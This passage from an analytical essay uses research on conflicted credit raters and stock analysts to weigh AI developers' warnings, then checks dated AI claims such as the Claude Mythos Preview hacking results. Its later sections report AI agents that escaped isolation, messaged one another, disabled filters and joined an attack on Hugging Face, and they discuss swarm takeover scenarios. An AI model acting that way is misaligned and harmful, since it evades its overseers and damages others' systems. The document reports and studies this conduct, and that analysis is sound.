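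Becker and Milbourn needed years of default data to judge whether ratings had become less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found a bias without waiting for defaults, by comparing how two agencies with different paying customers had rated the same bonds. People weighing a warning can use this method when outcomes are rare or haven't happened yet. They could compare an AI developer's account of its model's dangers with that of an evaluator the developer doesn't pay, provided that both examined the same version and answered the same question. They could also compare one speaker's statements when money depends on them and when it doesn't, as Herpfer and Maturana did with decisive ratings.

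Two such judgments may differ and still both be wrong in the same direction. An evaluator who relies on the developer for access to its models, for instance, could share the developer's bias without taking its money. The judgments may also differ because of skill or information, so the most useful comparison is of the same speaker before and after a change in payment, as at S&P in 1974.

Issuers want investors to be reassured, so the rating agencies they pay give too little warning, and a downgrade from one of them deserves extra weight. A listener can also adjust AI developers' warnings for their incentives, but developers may want either reassurance or alarm, so the credit rating case doesn't show whether to give their warnings more weight or less.

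## Stock analysts and how investors discount them

Credit rating agencies are biased towards the companies that pay them, but it is hard to tell how much investors allow for this. Stock analysts have a similar bias, and investors respond to them within hours by buying or selling shares. Economists have used the trading records to find out which investors correct for the bias.

### What analysts gain from optimism

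The analysts in these studies work for brokerages, many of which belong to investment banks. They follow about nine companies each on average, usually in one industry, and publish recommendations and earnings forecasts for them. A recommendation is advice on whether to buy or sell the shares, generally given on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". An earnings forecast is the profit per share that the analyst expects the company to report.

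An investment bank earns money from companies as well as investors, because it underwrites new shares (manages their sale to the public). Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys of executives who took their companies public in the 1990s. About 75% said the bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. According to an internal Morgan Stanley memo that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, the firm's objective was that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

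Optimism also brings in trading commissions. Anyone can act on a "buy", but a "sell" is useful mainly to people who already own the shares, since few investors bet on falling prices. Analysts also have reason to please company managers, who give them information, complain about low ratings and sometimes freeze out the analysts who issue them. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts bias their earnings forecasts to get better access to managers, whether or not their brokerage does any investment banking.

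Analysts have reasons to be accurate as well. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved up to a more prestigious firm or down to a less prestigious one. Extremely accurate forecasters were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who most often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for analysts covering companies their brokerage had underwritten, and for all analysts during the boom of the late 1990s.

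The optimism may still be sincere. Analysts often choose which companies to follow and may pick the ones they like, and a bank may underwrite a company because it thinks well of the business. Either habit would produce ratings that are too high even if analysts believed what they wrote.

### Ratings and returns

For *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004, published 2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar collected 121,130 analyst recommendations from October 1993 to December 2002. They called an analyst affiliated if the analyst's bank had recently underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or was about to underwrite its shares.

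| Analyst | Strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the company | 0.7% | 1.6% | 25.7% | 39.6% | 32.4% |
| Not affiliated with the company | 1.8% | 3.0% | 37.8% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| At a brokerage that never underwrites | 3.9% | 4.3% | 36.6% | 28.0% | 27.2% |

Fewer than one recommendation in twenty was a "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts, whose banks had underwritten the company's shares, issued the fewest. They issued 154, including 69 in 2002, when regulators were investigating the banks. Even at brokerages with no underwriting business, analysts issued about seven positive ratings for every negative one, so underwriting can't be the only reason ratings skewed positive.

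Affiliated analysts might be more positive because they know more. Underwriters study a company closely before selling its shares, and *Conflict or Credibility* argues that research from conflicted analysts was a credible way to pass on good inside information. If so, shares recommended by underwriters should have done better than those recommended by other analysts.

Michaely and Womack, by contrast, found that shares recommended by lead underwriters did worse than shares recommended by other analysts. They looked at 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and at the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued on them in the first year. In the month before the recommendation, the shares that lead underwriters recommended fell 1.6% relative to companies of similar size, while those that other analysts recommended rose 4.1%. This fits a suspicion that underwriters recommend shares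 to prop up the price. Over the following year, the underwriters' picks trailed similar companies by 5.3%, and the other analysts' picks beat them by 13.1%.

Michaely and Womack also found that at 12 of 14 brokerages, "buy" recommendations on companies the firm had not taken public did better in the long run than those on its own clients. Since the same firms made both sets of recommendations, a lack of skill can't explain the gap.

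In the later and larger sample, an investor who bought on every positive recommendation from an affiliated analyst and sold short on every negative one would have trailed the market by 17.8% over a year. Following unaffiliated analysts in the same way would have lost 4.5%, but that loss nearly disappears under a different method of adjusting for risk.

### Who discounts

Malmendier and Shanthikumar sorted trades on the New York Stock Exchange by size to see how investors respond to analysts' recommendations. They attributed trades of up to $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds, and left out those in between. For each group, they measured how far purchases outweighed sales on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day, compared with what was normal for that company and year. The table covers 86,962 recommendations from February 1994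 to July 2001. Its figures are in standard deviations of the group's usual balance of trades, and a plus sign means unusually heavy buying.

| Recommendation | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, unaffiliated analyst | Small traders, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Buy | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
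| Hold | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Sell | −0.12 | too few | −0.14 | too few |
| Strong sell | −0.10 | too few | −0.11 | too few |

Large traders behaved as if every favourable rating were one step too high. They bought on "strong buy", did nothing unusual on "buy" and sold on "hold". They didn't buy even on "strong buy" when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally, buying on "buy" and holding on "hold". They made no significant distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, except that they sold more heavily after the 27 "strong sell" ratings from affiliated ones.

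Small traders did worse as a result, with small trades around analysts' recommendations returning 4 to 5 percentage points a year less per dollar than large ones.

Individual investors may have ignored affiliation because they didn't know which bank underwrote which company, and finding out takes effort. That doesn't explain why they ignored the general lean toward favorable ratings, since anyone who follows recommendations will notice that almost none are "sell" and could mark them all down a step. Investors could also have avoided the conflict by using brokerages that never underwrite, many of which advertise the fact. A portfolio of the shares these brokerages rated "buy" or "strong buy" trailed the market by only 0.2% over a year, compared with 18.2% for affiliated analysts. Small traders reacted less to these brokerages' recommendations than to others.

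Malmendier and Shanthikumar also tested other explanations. The pattern was the same for analysts whom institutional investors voted stars each year, and for analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others, which counts against the explanation that small traders were following worse analysts. Large traders' trading peaked on the day of the recommendation, which counts against the explanation that they heard the news early and bought beforehand. The main weakness is that the size of a trade is only a proxy for who made it, and it became a poor proxy after about 2000, when institutions began splitting their orders into small pieces.

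Competition among analysts didn't reduce the bias. When more analysts covered a company, the affiliated analysts' ratings were further above the consensus. Scandal had more effect on investors. In August 2001 a lawsuit over biased advice brought heavy press coverage of analysts' conflicts, and by May 2002 the public had learned that Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch had privately called shares "crap" while recommending them. After that month, small traders began to sell on "hold" ratings and to buy on recommendations from brokerages that never underwrite. The skewed ratings had been public for years, but investors seem to have needed a vivid case before they adjusted for the bias.

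### Speaking in two tongues

None of this shows whether the analysts believed their own recommendations. An affiliated analyst who is too positive could be pleasing a client (strategic distortion) or could honestly admire a company that the bank chose because its staff admired it (sincere bias). *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) distinguishes the two using the recommendations and earnings forecasts that an analyst often publishes for the same company on the same day.

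Analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts reach different audiences. Small traders respond strongly to recommendations, but when an analyst revises an earnings forecast, they tend to buy whether the revision is up or down. Large traders buy after upward revisions and sell after downward ones. An inflated recommendation therefore attracts small investors and does the analyst little harm with large ones, who correct for it. An inflated forecast attracts no extra small investors and damages the analyst's reputation with professionals once the company reports its earnings. Company managers add to this difference in incentives, since they like glowing recommendations but prefer forecasts low enough for the company to beat.

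An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both the recommendation and the forecast, while one who is distorting strategically should inflate only the recommendation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar explain in a 2009 version of the study that this test can provide evidence of strategic distortion but can't rule it out. If an analyst's recommendations and forecasts rise and fall together, the analyst may still be exaggerating, because real beliefs can outweigh the exaggeration. But if the most positive recommendations go with the most pessimistic forecasts, sincere optimism is very hard to defend as the explanation.

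They measured optimism by comparing each recommendation or earnings forecast with the average of other analysts' current ones. Suppose an analyst rates a share "strong buy", which scores 5, when the average rating is 3.8. The recommendation's optimism score is 1.2. On the same day, the analyst forecasts earnings of $1.90 a share when the average forecast is $2.00 and the share price is $50. The forecast is below the average by 10 cents, or 0.2% of the share price, so its optimism score is −0.2. They measured strategic distortion as the difference between the two scores, here 1.4.

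For a fair comparison, the main tests covered only companies that had recently sold shares and only analysts who were affiliated with some companies and not with others. When these analysts covered companies they weren't affiliated with, more positive recommendations went with very slightly more positive forecasts, but the link was not statistically significant. For companies they were affiliated with, more positive recommendations went with more negative forecasts. A one-standard-deviation rise in the optimism of an affiliated analyst's recommendation went with a same-day forecast 59% more pessimistic than the average for affiliated analysts. This result is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

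Affiliated analysts also forecast lower long-term growth than unaffiliated analysts did. That doesn't fit the explanation that they gave low forecasts alongside "buy" ratings because they honestly expected a poor year followed by a very good decade.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also conclude that more than half of all analysts distort strategically, because the gap between recommendation and forecast was above zero in 56% of cases. This is weaker evidence, since pure noise would put about half the gaps above zero, and the median gap was only 0.02. The persistence of the gap is more convincing. An analyst with a positive gap on a company had a 62% chance of showing one again the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst without one. This pattern was as strong among unaffiliated analysts as among affiliated ones, so the measure seems to pick up motives that a list of underwriting deals would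 miss. A positive gap was much less predictive of the same analyst's gap on a different company (55% against 51%), which suggests that the motive lies more in the particular relationship than in the analyst's character.

*It's Showtime* found that analysts who got to speak early in companies' conference calls with investors, a sign of good connections with managers, had larger gaps between their forecasts and their recommendations. This was especially true when institutions owned few of the company's shares.

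In principle, the method could also work for AI companies. It needs only a speaker who addresses two audiences about the same thing, as long as one audience can check the speaker's claims.

### New rules for analysts

In 2002 and 2003 American regulators tried to separate research from investment banking. New stock-exchange and industry rules barred bankers from pressing analysts for favourable recommendations or influencing their pay and appraisals. Twelve large banks also agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement that imposed further restrictions.

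*Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on analysts after the settlement. The banks involved became less optimistic in their recommendations, and one team found less bias in recommendations and earnings forecasts generally. But analysts remained reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations on their banks' clients, and another team found that shares with better recommendations still performed worse afterwards. In a 2015 survey, 44% of analysts still said that success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions affected their pay. The paper's own data show that after 2004, affiliated analysts continued to set more optimistic target prices (the price they expect a share to reach) than unaffiliated analysts.

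The rules dealt with pressure from bankers, but that was only one reason analysts were optimistic. Analysts still needed access to managers, and brokerages still earned commissions when small investors bought.

### When speakers disclose their conflicts

An easier remedy is to make speakers disclose their interests and let listeners adjust for them. By 2004 the business channel CNBC was showing a graphic whenever an analyst on air owned shares in the company being discussed or worked for a firm that did business with it.

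*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy in a laboratory. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they could see only from a distance, and earned more for being accurate. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some advisers with this conflict of interest knew that the estimator would be told about it, and others knew that the estimator would not.

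Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse and earned the advisers more money. Suppose an adviser who thinks a jar holds $20 says $23 when the conflict is secret and $27 when it is disclosed. An estimator who subtracts $2 because of the disclosure guesses $25, which is further from the truth than if the conflict had stayed secret.

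The researchers suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, as the biased speaker does in the theory of cheap talk. They may also feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found the effect again, but it doesn't appear everywhere. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure in an experiment. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could even make advice less biased when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. The effect on the speaker therefore seems to depend on the setting. Merely disclosing that a conflict exists also doesn't tell listeners how much to discount the advice, so most people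 have to guess.

### Discounting too much

Small traders in the 1990s discounted analysts' recommendations too little. Someone who had read about Blodget might have ignored analysts altogether. That would have been safer than taking them literally, but the trader would have lost the information in their recommendations.

Analysts' ratings were too high, but their ranking of companies was still useful. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested a strategy of buying only on "strong buy" and selling on every other rating, including "buy". This reduced the loss from following affiliated analysts from 17.8% to 3.9%, and the loss from following unaffiliated analysts from 4.5% to 2.5%. Barber and others had earlier found that buying the most highly recommended shares and betting against the least recommended beat comparable investments by more than 4% a year before trading costs, but not reliably after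 them.

Analysts' unfavorable opinions were the most informative. In Michaely and Womack's sample, a new "buy" raised the share price by 3.5% over three days, and the withdrawal of a "buy" cut it by 12.7%. Some of that fall may have been a reaction to the bad news that prompted the analyst to act. But Bayes' rule also implies a strong reaction when someone who gains from optimism turns pessimistic, and an investor who dismissed all analysts as salesmen would have missed that signal.

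The large traders avoided both mistakes because they could measure the analysts' bias and correct for it. They could see how rarely analysts said "sell" and how the recommended shares had done.

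## Which AI warnings can be checked against events

Forecasts of human extinction can never build a track record, but AI developers and their critics have also made many smaller claims, some of which events have already tested.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.000001. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.998, but nobody will be alive to record the result. The lower estimate will therefore always get the better recorded score. This pushes forecasters towards reassurance, since one who cared only about her record would say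 0% whatever she believed.

A researcher who warns of a 10% risk of extinction loses little credibility if it doesn't happen, though. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the two researchers equally likely to have the right number. After a decade without extinction, the listener should still give the one who said 10% a 47% chance of having been right. Had that researcher said 90%, the chance would be 9%. So speakers who gain from alarm can safely name 10% or 20%, and risk their reputation only if they claim near certainty.

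Precautions make warnings even harder to check against events. If governments and companies slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, those who gave the warnings can credit the precautions, while skeptics can say the danger was never real. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety testers with the access of employees, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Precautions like these make it less risky to raise an alarm, because they give the speaker an excuse if nothing happens.

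A warning that gives no date can never be proven wrong. Veiga notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and 75 years later that forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the hacking risks of the latest models, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". The next month OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An admirer could count that as a correct prediction, but Amodei had set no date by which the warning would have been wrong if nothing had happened.

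### Dated claims, from 2019 to 2026

The table lists warnings and reassurances that are specific enough to check at least in part, with verdicts as of 5 December 2026.

| Made | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI: GPT-2 is too open to misuse to release in full | Review after six months | False alarm about that model |
| Jan 2022 | LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that objects move with the table they sit on | No date | Wrong by 2023 |
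| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Too early, and far off so far |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei: "powerful AI" could arrive in one to two years | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Too early |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic: its best model is much worse at exploiting software flaws than at finding them | No date | True, but out of date in a month |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview can exploit flaws in all major systems and has found thousands of severe ones | Details within months | Ability largely confirmed, severity overstated |
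| Apr 2026 | Anthropic: its checks keep it from flooding programmers with reports | No date | Wrong by the autumn |
| Apr 2026 | Sceptics: there is little evidence for the Mythos claims | No date | Fair then, overtaken since |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei: AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6–12 months | Mar to Sept 2027 | Too early |
| Sept 2026 | Security experts: that is far-fetched | Mar to Sept 2027 | Too early |

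OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have prevented some harm, but anyone has been able to download the full model since then, and the wave of fakes OpenAI feared did not follow. OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about the technology, since later and much stronger text generators did make fake text easy to produce.

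Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it, however powerful the model became. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions. His forecast was about ability, not safety, but people who reassure the public about AI often rely on claims that models have limits of this kind.

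In a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first year passed without either happening, and the forecast runs until 2030. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is in the direction Amodei predicted but far smaller, and part of it may have other causes. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

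The forecast of "powerful AI" can be checked sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Amodei thought such systems could arrive within one to two years. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines them by properties such as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and being able to prove unsolved theorems. AI systems have already proved unsolved theorems, so judges will need to agree on how many of the properties a system must have. The arrival of powerful AI will not settle the essay's claim that a "country" of millions of such systems would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

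### What the Mythos warning claimed and what followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

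*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that thousands more flaws of high or critical severity had been found. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely give details. Instead, it published hashes, short digital fingerprints of the hidden reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against its fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic already had the finding in April, but not that the flaw was severe.

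Anthropic relied on a sample of 198 reports to assess severity. Its contractors checked them by hand and agreed exactly with the model's grade in 89% of cases. Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of "thousands" rested on just those 198 reviews.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a much larger check. Reviewers, nearly all of them at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had graded high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Chance can't explain the drop from 89% in the earlier sample of 198, because a random sample of that size should be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. That sample probably wasn't typical, since Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first.

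After the correction, the estimate is still nearly 3,900 severe flaws, or 62.4% of the 6,202 open-source flaws the model had graded high or critical, although reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 by then. Tom's Hardware was right to distrust the sample, but the claim of thousands of severe flaws was not invented.

Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible software flaws on its public dashboard by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) gives the totals on 22 May as 1,596 reported and 97 fixed.

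The security company VulnCheck judged the same dashboard to show a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains why the two counts differ. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service, so both have a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the figures they used.

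The evidence against the model's severity grades has grown. According to VulnCheck figures cited by KIberblick, Claude graded 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those grades to 51.3%. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. KIberblick could not view the LinkedIn post behind the curl figures.

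Anthropic's reassurances from the same spring held up less well than its claims about its models' abilities. In April Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company's checks kept it from sending maintainers an unmanageable amount of work. By May some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November it had sent 3,225 reports without outside review, many at the maintainers' request, and some may be false alarms. In March Anthropic had written, correctly, that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus had written a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

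The critics' complaints from that spring have become dated too. CSO reported that VulnCheck could at first attribute only one published flaw to Glasswing. VulnCheck's November count was 442, though this includes every flaw credited to Anthropic, not just to Glasswing. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, complained that no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding. Anthropic's dashboard now names flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel that outsiders can look up.

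Outside tests support much of the claim about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the simulated company network had no active defences, so the result doesn't show what the model could do against a defended network.

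Anthropic had also warned that other companies would soon have similar models. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

It is harder to judge whether these models have made the world more dangerous. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. But defenders heard about those flaws first, and the list leaves out anything attackers found with AI by themselves. Glasswing may also have prevented attacks, though this explanation is weaker because a comparable model has been on sale for seven months. So far, it seems most likely that Anthropic described the model's ability fairly but overrated many of the flaws. VulnCheck's count does not yet show an increase in harm.

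### The internet in 6 to 12 months

Amodei based his September warning on the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage.

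Amodei wrote only that such a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, using a network of hijacked computers that defenders could not easily remove. The window for his warning runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. If a swarm does this by then, he was right, but he may also have been right about the capability if nobody tries it.

Several security experts made the opposite forecast within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought a takeover would be nearly impossible and expensive because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm needs a steady supply of computing power, unlike ordinary networks of hijacked machines.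 The Hugging Face agents had also been running with their safety filters off. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by breaking into a few widely used software providers.

These sceptics gave no probabilities, so "far-fetched" could mean 5% or 0.01%. Both sides will be able to claim they were right in September 2027 unless they agree on what "take over" would mean in practice, a question Dhamani raised. They might agree, for example, that Amodei was right if a swarm seizes a tenth of the machines in a sealed copy of a large network with working defences.

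### Short-run indicators

Forecasters can look for an early event that is more likely if a long-run claim is true, rather than wait for the claim's outcome. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. The listener also thinks an AI agent has an 80% chance of breaking through live defences in a test next year if a catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a break-in would raise the listener's estimate of catastrophe to 18%, and no break-in would lower it to under 4%.

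AISI's measurements of hacking ability are one such indicator. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over five months, the slower rate implies growth of about 54%, and the faster one slightly more than 100%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, so a disinterested public body had underestimated the progress. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

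An indicator can settle an argument only if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean, and even then it may not settle much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, a worried one that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical one that put it at 0.12%. The participants spent weeks looking for questions with answers due by 2030 that would move both sides. The researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Many indicators also measure what AI systems can do, while much of the disagreement is about what they will do and whether people can stop them.

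### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to check them against. Organisers put careful forecasters into two groups that work separately, and reward each group for predicting the other's median answer. A forecaster who knows that the others are trying hard to find the truth should do best by doing the same. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters scored this way were roughly as accurate as those rewarded for being right.

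The method fails when someone knows something that the others don't. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10% but expects the other group to say 2%. She scores best by answering 2%, which leaves out what she knows. In the export example, economists whose clients judged them by their colleagues' average drifted to the public forecast for the same reason. Keeping the groups apart limits this drift, but two groups that overlook the same thing will reward each other for it.

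### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they are right, so the sceptic can instead pay first and get back a larger sum if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

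Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even on the bet if the chance of the world ending is 50%. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% a year above inflation, the break-even chance falls to about 35%, because $100 now is worth more than $100 in 13 years. The bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, and people borrow at rates like that without expecting the world to end.

A bet on extinction is a weaker test of belief when the claimed risk is smaller. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade should be willing to accept $1,000 now and repay about $1,111, plus ordinary interest, after ten years if humanity survives. The extra $111 comes to about 1.1% a year, so anyone short of cash might take the deal whatever they thought of AI. The sceptic also has to trust the borrower to save for a repayment that the borrower thinks may never come due. At small stakes, both parties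 may care more about looking sincere than about the money.

Bets work better on nearer events, because both sides can collect. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The loser will give to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. Brundage's side makes sense only if he was at least 91% sure of winning, which is far more precise than most public statements about AI.

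## What AI developers gain and lose by warning

Critics have suggested that an AI developer might warn of catastrophe even if there were no danger, to advertise its models, draw attention away from harm those models already do, bring in rules that rivals can't afford to follow, or attract staff. Warning can also hurt a developer. In June 2026, it may have contributed to Anthropic losing the use of its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

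### Advertising

Buyers and investors struggle to judge how good a model is, especially before the public can use it. A warning can persuade them that it is good, because a system able to kill everyone would have to be very capable. Serazio jokes that AI that can end civilisation can surely handle some work emails. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She notes that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but that by spring 2026 he and his peers had moved on to warning about job losses. Thomas Germain made a similar case for BBC Future in April 2026. That month Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, accused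 Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a method he had used himself, according to Olson.

Experiments support the first step of this argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines about AI catastrophe. On a five-point scale, these readers rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher than people who saw no headlines. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also found that a single session of reading about AI's dangers shifted people's views substantially, although only 97 participants read those texts. Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might want to buy a subscription or might want AI banned, and neither study measured whether readers became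 keener to buy AI products or invest in the companies.

Lennard (2026), who suspects the companies' motives, nonetheless notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in September. If warnings impressed investors, the shares should have risen. This is a rough test, since many things move share prices and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet listed its shares.

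The advertising theory fits some warnings much better than others. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was dangerously good at hacking, it was also describing a useful skill, because defenders need to find the same software flaws as attackers. A company's admission that its model disobeyed instructions is harder to use as a selling point. A bank wants a capable assistant, but not one that breaks into other firms' computers, as the models in the July disclosures did.

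Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that sincere warnings sound like hype because the big AI companies are often describing progress that outsiders can't observe. The companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data for future models months ahead. But a company with nothing to show could say the same thing, so outsiders learn little from a warning about an unreleased model until someone else has tested it.

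### Drawing attention from present harms

A newspaper column about extinction takes space that could have gone to surveillance or pollution. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who made the same complaint in Germain's article and gave environmental damage and the exploitation of workers as examples.

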